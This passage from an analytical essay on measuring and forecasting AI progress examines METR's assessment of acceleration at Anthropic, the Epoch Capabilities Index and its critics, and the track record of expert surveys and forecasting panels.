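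Toby Ord objected that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which might have produced a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he put the acceleration at about 1.4 times. Forecasts should not assume that a one-off jump will repeat. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year, and last year it gained 14 plus a single jump of 5. It advanced 1.9 times as fast last year, but next year's forecast should be 14 points rather than 19. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos was a reasonable reading of the public models, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had left unredacted.

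METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the rate of progress doubled, for example, AI added 0.8 of the old rate and everything else added 0.2. Part of the argument is that the acceleration began around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But as nostalgebraist suggested, Anthropic may also have scaled up reinforcement learning at about that time. Outsiders can't test that explanation, but METR could because it saw data on the company's reinforcement learning.

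The redactions are the biggest problem with the assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledged that the public must rely on METR's judgment more than it should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason to withhold them, but it means readers have to treat the 80% figure as the informed opinion of people who saw the data.

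Staff estimates are weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Even if the estimate were accurate, overall progress might speed up far less. By Amdahl's law, if about half of the development process became 12 times faster while training runs and other delays stayed the same, the whole process would be only about 1.8 times faster.

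A randomised experiment would avoid some of these problems. METR's *Notas de investigación* describes a pilot from 30 November in which METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. The participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster. This design can isolate the effect of a better model on one task, but not its effect on a company's choice of research projects.

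METR also looked for limits in compute, data and algorithms that might stop the acceleration within a year, and found no evidence of a major one. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view had changed several times during the assessment. Even without an obvious bottleneck, progress might not accelerate further, because ideas could become harder to find so fast that more AI labour would only keep progress steady. The estimates of returns to research effort for chess programs and other software were too uncertain to show whether this would happen.

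OpenAI's own figures suggest a smaller effect. It measured its progress at 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the industry's best models since late 2024. That is 17% faster, but the two rates cover different sets of models, so the difference doesn't measure acceleration at OpenAI. OpenAI's rate is also an average over a period that began when the agents were much weaker.

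An index can also miss changes that matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI ability has the equal-sized units needed to say "twice as fast". METR's result is best read as a statement about benchmarks, but it would still have surprised many forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and said after the report that he had been seriously wrong.

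Anthropic's threshold for stronger precautions is two years of progress in one year. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report understated the acceleration. In a later filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expected from its next models.

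### Naam's case against the extrapolations

Ramez Naam instead uses the companies' data to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete reliably. He compares the forecasts with the length of the tasks that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time.

| Source of the forecast | Ratio to OpenAI's figure | Ratio to Google's figure |
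|---|---|---|
| Index scores of matching models, converted to METR time horizons | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research | 111 | 114 |
| Best models on 1 September, converted in the same way | 133 | 177 |

The last row starts from a predicted horizon of 26.7 hours, so the real figures would be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

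A rough calculation from the success rates OpenAI published for March and October shows how much depends on the 80%. It uses METR's logistic formula and treats the tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

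Measured by the 50% horizon, agents improved on real research almost as quickly as they had on METR's tasks, but measured by the 80% horizon, they hardly improved. OpenAI's figures therefore support Naam's point about reliability, but they don't show that progress on real work was slow in general. The 80% estimates are also sensitive to small changes in the data, because they are extrapolated from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have started at about 6 minutes and nearly tripled.

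Critics have objected that some of the tasks may be impossible. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in a system the agent has no permission to change. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Assuming the average slope on METR's tasks, this would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of five. If 19% are impossible, the factor would be 33, enough to account for Naam's smallest ratio. The 50% horizon would shrink much less, by a factor of about 1.5 with 15% impossible. Nobody has published the share of impossible tasks, so they could explain a little of the gap or most of it.

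Another objection is that converting index scores into time horizons can introduce errors, especially at the top of the range. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours even at 50% success, so a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success is an extrapolation. That makes the ratios of 133 and 177 less reliable than the ratios for matching models.

Anthropic might also be far ahead of the other two companies, which could help explain the largest ratios, because those use the best models from any company. It would not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare like with like. Naam points out that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls its redactions irresponsible. Until it publishes such data, nobody outside the company can tell whether its agents handle much longer tasks.

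The human times may not be comparable either. METR's times come from newcomers to a project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as the project's regular staff. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, a task it rates at 12 minutes could take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours. That difference would explain much of the gap.

Even a large gap would not contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because agents can speed up research without reliably completing long tasks. People can divide the work into short pieces, discard failed attempts and choose what to do next. Rodriguez notes that *AI 2027* did not expect AI to double the pace of research until early 2027. If METR and Naam are both right, the scenario predicted the acceleration a few months too late and was more than a hundredfold too optimistic about the tasks AI could do alone.

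## One number for many abilities: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Naam's critique and METR's assessment of Anthropic both relied on versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI built it because a single benchmark can track progress only for the short time it takes models to go from scoring near zero to scoring near full marks. An index that combines easy and hard benchmarks can track progress for much longer.

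### How the index joins old tests to new ones

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic curve used for chess ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is how much each extra point of capability adds to the log-odds.

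The scale needs two fixed points, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This example instead uses two imaginary models as the fixed points, A at 130 and B at 150, which have both taken an old test and a new one. Log-odds are in brackets.

| | Model A (130) | Model B (150) | Slope | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 50% (0) | 88% (2) | 0.10 | 130 |
| New test | 12% (−2) | 73% (1) | 0.15 | 143 |

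On the old test, B's 20-point lead in capability gives it two more units of log-odds than A, so the slope is 2/20, or 0.10. A scored 50%, so the test's difficulty equals A's capability. The same steps give the new test a slope of 3/20 and a difficulty of about 143. If a third model then scores 95% on the new test, its log-odds of 2.9 put its capability 20 points above that test's difficulty, at 163. The model has never taken the old test, but the formula predicts that it would score 96%.

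Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Real scores never fit this neatly, so their software searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that gave the smallest squared errors. It used no release dates or compute figures, so the method assumes no trend over time. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41 and notes that Google DeepMind funded the original paper. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) explains that Epoch has since changed the statistics to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty, so each model now has a range of plausible values.

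Anyone watching a single benchmark can misjudge the pace of progress, because the same gain in capability raises scores more quickly on a benchmark with a steeper slope. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the ARC puzzles and WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, have the same difficulty, 145.4. But a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC, and about 35 on WeirdML. If capability rose by 14 points a year, that climb would take about 11 months on ARC and two and a half years on WeirdML.

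### The faster climb since 2024

The top score on the index barely rose for most of 2023. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the first model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5. The leading reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

In November 2026 Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against an earlier high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Zvi, in *AI #195*, noted that GPT-6.2 Astra matched it within days. A straight line through the reasoning models released up to June would have predicted 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend but still, just about, inside the range that Epoch expected for a single model. (The comparison is rough, because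 Epoch refits all the scores as new results arrive, and a model's number can shift without anyone testing it again.)

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI split the leading models by date instead of by type. It estimated progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The first reasoning models came out five months after that date, which is some evidence against the theory that they caused the speedup. However, a turning point estimated from a few record-setting models can easily be off by a few months.

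To test whether progress had accelerated, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines, one before and one after a date chosen by computer to give the best fit. They counted the change as an acceleration if the second slope was at least twice the first. On the historical data the ratio was 1.95, just below that threshold.

They also tested the method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. With a moderate amount of noise, it detected a true doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of the cases in which nothing had changed. If a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-five chance that progress has doubled in speed, an alarm should raise that estimate only to about 40%, even if the method never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation.

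In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI applied a stricter test to eight kinds of curve, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. The researchers fitted each curve to the index scores of models released by June 2024, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. This test is a much better guide for forecasters than closeness of fit, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly.

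The pair of straight lines did best overall on the three measures that showed acceleration: the index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence about whether it is still speeding up, and two straight lines give a very different forecast for 2028 than a hyperbola does. The pair also had some benefit of hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to start a new line in September.

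On the fourth measure, built from WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at coding under limits as tight as WeirdML's. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

### How many abilities are there?

A single number is useful only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and they mostly do. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with the formula's predictions. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. That figure slightly overstates the formula's predictive accuracy, because the researchers had fitted the formula to the same scores.

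Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did well.

Epoch's Greg Burnham looked for such patterns with principal component analysis. The technique finds the combination of benchmarks on which models differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. Ho and colleagues report that two combinations explained most of the variation, and that one of them was close to the index. Burnham named the other "Claudiness", because models that score high on it are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models tended to be.

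That profile is changing. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's lead in software had persisted, but that the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. These comparisons use a separate index for each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each index keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. A mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well at mathematics as a typical language model with a general score of 160. It doesn't show how the model compares with people, or whether it is better at mathematics than at coding in any absolute sense.

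Other researchers have also summarised models with a few underlying abilities. Ho and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, and note that their own measure, unlike some earlier ones, doesn't assume a relationship between performance and training compute or task length. Similarly, psychologists have long found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test.

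This is consistent with the evidence that AI is jagged. Correlation measures whether the same models come out ahead on two tests, not how well they do. If three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on one test and 5%, 10% and 15% on another, the correlation is perfect, yet every model is good at the first task and poor at the second. Real scores can also be far apart, even within mathematics. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index score of 142 got 78% on a mock mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath.

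The correlation between fields also depends on how much the models differ in general ability. Suppose a model's score in each field is its general level plus a quirk specific to that field, and the quirks have a standard deviation of 5 points. If general levels have a standard deviation of 15 points, as they might in a database that mixes old and new models, scores in two fields will have a correlation of 0.90. Among similar models, whose general levels have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation drops to about 0.26, even though the quirks are the same size. So the index is useful for explaining why a 2026 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything, but much less useful for choosing between two leading models for a particular job.

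An analysis of existing benchmarks can also find only the dimensions of ability that those benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If no benchmark in it requires a robot to do household tasks, such as clearing a table, the analysis will not find a dimension for household work, however slowly AI is improving at it.

### Does the vertical axis mean anything?

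Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as a rise from 100 to 110. Critics argued in 2026 that nothing justifies treating the scale as linear, and that the scores rank models but do not measure the distances between them.

If three models are at 130, 140 and 150, moving the top one to 170 and stretching every benchmark's curve to match would make the second gap three times the first. The predicted benchmark scores would stay the same, so no benchmark result could show which version was right. The stretched version is ruled out only by the assumption that every benchmark follows the same logistic shape, apart from its difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues chose that shape for its simplicity, and real benchmarks follow it only approximately. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has a similar limitation. Diamond is one point above corundum,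 at 10 versus 9, but is several times as hard.

Some of the most common claims about AI, such as that its progress is exponential, depend on the scale used to measure it. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, or grows about sevenfold a year. The same models therefore make steady, linear progress on Epoch's chart and exponential progress on METR's. The two scales are related roughly as decibels are to watts, and neither shows the one true shape of AI progress.

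The critics also object that the benchmarks have changed. Scores near zero or full marks reveal little about a model's ability, so old models' places on the index depend mainly on old tests, and new models' places on new ones. Many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. If coding ability rose by 20 points a year and everything else by 5, an index that weighted them equally would rise by 12.5 points a year. With 80% of the weight on coding, it would rise by 17. A chart that switched from the first weighting to the second would show an acceleration even though neither ability was improving faster.

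The critics estimate that the newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, which would fit this explanation. METR's chart may have the same problem, because it combines very short tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply. If so, it would not be independent confirmation that progress sped up in 2024.

This is a serious objection, though it doesn't explain everything. If the axis had a kink at one level of capability, every company's progress should appear to speed up when its models reached that level. But in nostalgebraist's comparison of companies, OpenAI sped up when its best models scored in the 130s, and Anthropic only when its best scored near 150, so a kink at a single score can't explain both. A shift in the mix of benchmarks still could, if the new tests happened to suit OpenAI's models first and Anthropic's later. The cleanest check would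 be to run models from 2023 to 2026 on one fixed set of tests with a wide enough range of difficulty that no model scored near zero or near full marks, but few such tests exist.

The objection doesn't affect the order of models, apart from close calls, or the long stretch in which hardly anything beat GPT-4. The index can still predict how a model will do on a benchmark it hasn't taken. It can also still measure time lags, which are useful for forecasters. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. To calculate that lag, Epoch only has to find when a closed model first reached the same score, and stretching the axis would not change the date. But a claim that progress has doubled requires equal units, so it holds only for the scale used to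 measure it.

### The average and the last ability

Even with a better axis, it would still be hard to tell when AI will be able to do a whole range of work. Suppose the work needs five abilities, and AI reaches human level in two of them in 2026 and in the others in 2027, 2029 and 2036.

| Milestone | Year |
|---|---|
| Human level in most of the abilities (three of five) | 2027 |
| Human level in four of five | 2029 |
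| Human level in all five | 2036 |

Four of the five abilities are in place by 2029, but anything that needs all five has to wait until 2036. That date would stay the same even if the first four all arrived a year early.

An average can look even better than a count because very high scores offset low ones. Suppose that in 2027 a model scores 40 and 30 points above people in two abilities, the same as people in a third, and 10 and 50 points below them in the other two. Its average is 2 points above the human level, though it still falls short in two of the five abilities.

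Something like this happened in October 2026, when the index was near its record. Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had given six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to find out whether AI could automate the organisation. The answer was "not yet". That summer, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had described a test built on a complex board game, which suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. An employer would find it hard to keep someone who couldn't learn from experience, however good they were at mathematics. But a weak ability can improve quickly. On another strategy game, *Slay the Spire*, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty in six months.

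Much of the disagreement about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive comes from people having different ones of these milestones in mind. Zvi mentions in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". That is a reasonable description of a system that has reached the second row of the table but not the third. Someone who reserves the term for the third row could agree with Mollick about everything the model can do and still expect AGI to be ten years away.

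AGI forecasts can differ widely even between milestones that many people would treat as the same. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of these forecasts, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI mainly as systems that can do *most* economically valuable work at or above human level. The large survey of AI researchers they discuss instead used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that outperform people at *every* task. The survey's median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

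The wait for the last ability can't explain all of that difference. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, which can take much longer than inventing it. They add that rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Researchers may also not have thought hard about how the two dates fit together.

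Uncertainty also widens the gap between "most" and "all". If each of five abilities has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, and the chances are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least four will have arrived by then but only a 33% chance that all five will. In practice the chances are not independent, because a better training method or a shortage of chips would affect several abilities at once. This brings the two figures closer together. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the definition of AGI and on the chance of each ability arriving by 2030, but still disagree about AGI because only one of them expects the abilities to arrive together.

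Sarma and colleagues found that people still disagree a good deal even when they use the same definition. Researchers with similar training who work in the same organisations and have the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing.

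## Forecasts made field by field, and how they turned out

People who agree on a definition of AGI still give very different dates for it. They might give better answers to a question about something they have watched for years, such as how far their own field has come. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, started asking specialists that question in 2012.

### Hanson's survey

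In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson asked people with about twenty years in a field how much of the distance to human-level ability the field had covered in that time, and whether progress had noticeably sped up. His own answer for reasoning with probabilities was 5% to 10%, with no acceleration, and a few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. He kept collecting answers at talks and workshops until 2017.

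The table gives a selection. The last column shows how many more years each field would need at the same pace, which is twenty divided by the share covered, minus the twenty already spent.

| Field | Who answered | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | – | 80 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last five years | 180 |
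| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | – | Over 3,980 |

Constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that obey a set of rules (as when drawing up a timetable), was an exception. Two experts said programs had already matched or surpassed people at it twenty years earlier.

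Hanson suspected that 5% to 10% was typical, which implies another 180 to 380 years. He concluded that at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

That conclusion holds only if people can judge how far away the endpoint is. Specialists know which problems in their field are unsolved, but not how much work each will take or whether one method will solve several of them. The conclusion also depends on progress continuing at a constant rate. A field that covers 0.25% of the distance a year and has 95% left would need 380 years at that rate, but only about 29 if its pace doubled every five years.

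Forecasts also depend on whether the fields are treated as independent. If each field has to reach human level slowly and on its own, a system that can do everything can't arrive until most of them have. But training large neural networks on text improved language, programming and mathematics together, and the benchmark data behind Epoch's index suggest that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences between models.

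Hanson's argument for expecting steady progress, as AI Impacts summarises it, is that if progress doesn't come in large lumps and nobody knows how close the goal is, there is little reason to think AI is five years away rather than halfway there. He also told people to judge each field as researchers had defined it twenty years before, since anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves out abilities that nobody had yet thought of as a field, where some of the fastest progress may occur.

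The language estimates have proved the least accurate. Assuming a constant rate of progress, Kautz's answer implied human-level language ability near the end of the 22nd century, yet within ten years language models were writing research papers. Models also got nearly full marks on ARC puzzles, which test something close to analogical reasoning. The pessimistic answers about robots and explanations look more accurate, because robots still fail at most household tasks and the expert graders at First Proof found many correct AI proofs badly explained.

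### Why newcomers gave shorter estimates

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares the answers Hanson collected with a larger set from 2016, when AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how far their area had come since they joined it. Extrapolating both sets in the same way puts human-level AI (HLAI) a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's group and 36 years for the 2016 group. In the 2016 survey, 67% thought progress was accelerating, compared with 44% of those in Hanson's survey who answered that question.

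Experience explains part of the gap. Answers implied 24 more years among researchers with under ten years in their area, 86 among those with at least ten, and 142 among those with at least twenty, though the last group had only eight people.

Acceleration could produce such a pattern even if everyone saw the same facts. Suppose a field covered 2% of the distance in fifteen years and another 10% in the next five. A veteran of all twenty years would report 12% progress, which implies 147 more years to cover the remaining 88%. A newcomer who arrived for the last five would report 10% in that time, which implies 44 more years. The newcomer's forecast is better if the recent pace lasts, and the veteran's is better if the speedup was temporary. AI Impacts notes that newcomers may also overrate recent work.

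In 2016, answers from researchers who described their area as machine learning in general implied human-level performance in 32 years, while answers from those who named narrower areas implied 44. This is also odd, because a system that had mastered the whole field should have mastered its parts.

### Four surveys and a mathematics problem

AI Impacts has also asked researchers for the date by which they see a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The figures below come from its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

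| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

If researchers had been using all the available evidence, later surveys should have been about as likely to make the date later as earlier. Three moves in the same direction could easily be chance, and the respondents changed each time, but a total shift of 19 years over an eight-year period suggests that researchers had been adjusting their forecasts too slowly.

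AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Todd reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem the month the survey came out, about 28 years earlier than forecast.

The answers were also hard to reconcile. The median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task, presumably including mathematical research, by 2042, but not to solve a famous mathematical problem until 12 years later. As in the 2023 survey, the median date for full automation of all occupations was much later, in 2098. Hanson had warned that people are overconfident when they estimate distant, abstract events.

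Researchers' forecasts were more accurate for nearer and more concrete milestones. About seven years after the 2016 survey, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed its 32 milestones and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. AI could write high-school essays in 2022, earlier than the median forecast of 2026. Researchers had also expected AI to fold laundry and beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* by about 2022, but it still could not do either.

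*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model by 2028. Agents that complete day-long software projects can probably do both already, so those forecasts were about right or somewhat too slow.

The sample could bias the results in either direction. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. But Portfolio reports that only 10% of those invited to the 2024 survey replied, and that the survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. Those researchers would have known most about what was coming in mathematics.

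### Forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sponsored a forecasting contest in 2021 that included two benchmarks, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (exam questions). For June 2022, the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH, where the result was 50.3%, and 57.1% on MMLU, where it was 67.5%. In log-odds, they underestimated MATH by 1.9 and MMLU by only 0.4.

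The MATH record came from Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text that wrote out its reasoning and took a majority vote among many answers. Google released it at the end of June. The previous published record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have looked slightly too high if the contest had closed a month earlier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) quotes Steinhardt's later finding that progress on benchmarks had been faster than forecast and that experts had been even further off.

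The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey for 2025 with much better results. Its 421 forecasters predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of the year. They were recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI found that most were early in their careers and that half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast, in log-odds |
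|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | −0.5 |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |

(RE-Bench sets human experts' performance at 1, so its scores have no log-odds.)

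The forecasts were too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and almost exactly right on two. The Cybench forecasts were too low because some respondents expected companies to withhold high scores, which might suggest that their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench, some assumed that scores were in the steep part of an S-curve and would soon reach the top, but they levelled off before that.

The errors were larger outside the benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculated that the growth rates they mentioned would have produced at most about $19 billion even from the right figure. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's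 most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. It also surveys superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored some of its forecasts in October 2026.

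| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
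| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All of these forecasts were too low, and the largest errors were in mathematics and programming. The AI Digest's respondents correctly predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, so the benchmark was not inherently unpredictable. But Todd, answering later, expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. Epoch AI's repairs to the test in 2026 raised the highest possible score, which no one could have allowed for, but AI had passed Todd's forecast before the repairs.

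The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) also gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. These forecasts look poor now, but one in ten events with a 10% chance should happen, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the median was unreasonable. It does help distinguish between the experts, because the top quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and the bottom quarter at most 10%. The result therefore favours the top quarter over the bottom by at least five to one.

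Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

### Cotra's forecast and the choice of trend

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model's time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She withdrew the forecast in early March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

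She started from about five hours in late 2025, extended the long-run trend to get slightly under 20 hours, and added a few hours in case the faster recent trend was the right one. The table shows how much the forecast depends on which trend is used. It extends a five-hour horizon from late November 2025 to the end of 2026, using METR's doubling times from before and after it revised its tasks later in January.

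| Trend fitted to models released since | Old doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Revised doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 207 days | 19 hours | 196 days | 21 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 27 hours | 131 days | 42 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 64 hours | 89 days | 115 hours |

Cotra's 80% point of 40 hours was well below what the most recent trend implied, even on the old figures. Her new guess in March was over 100 hours, close to what the fastest trend implies.

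The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, and she didn't rely on it alone. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, though from very precise specifications.

She also doubted that time horizons would remain meaningful at that length. Debugging one failed test is hard to divide among several people, but most projects that take months consist of smaller tasks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and coordinate with each other, they might handle much larger projects without becoming more capable individually. She thought this probably wouldn't work fully, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months.

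80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that many experts pushed their AGI dates back during 2025, then brought them forward again. Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view within two months.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

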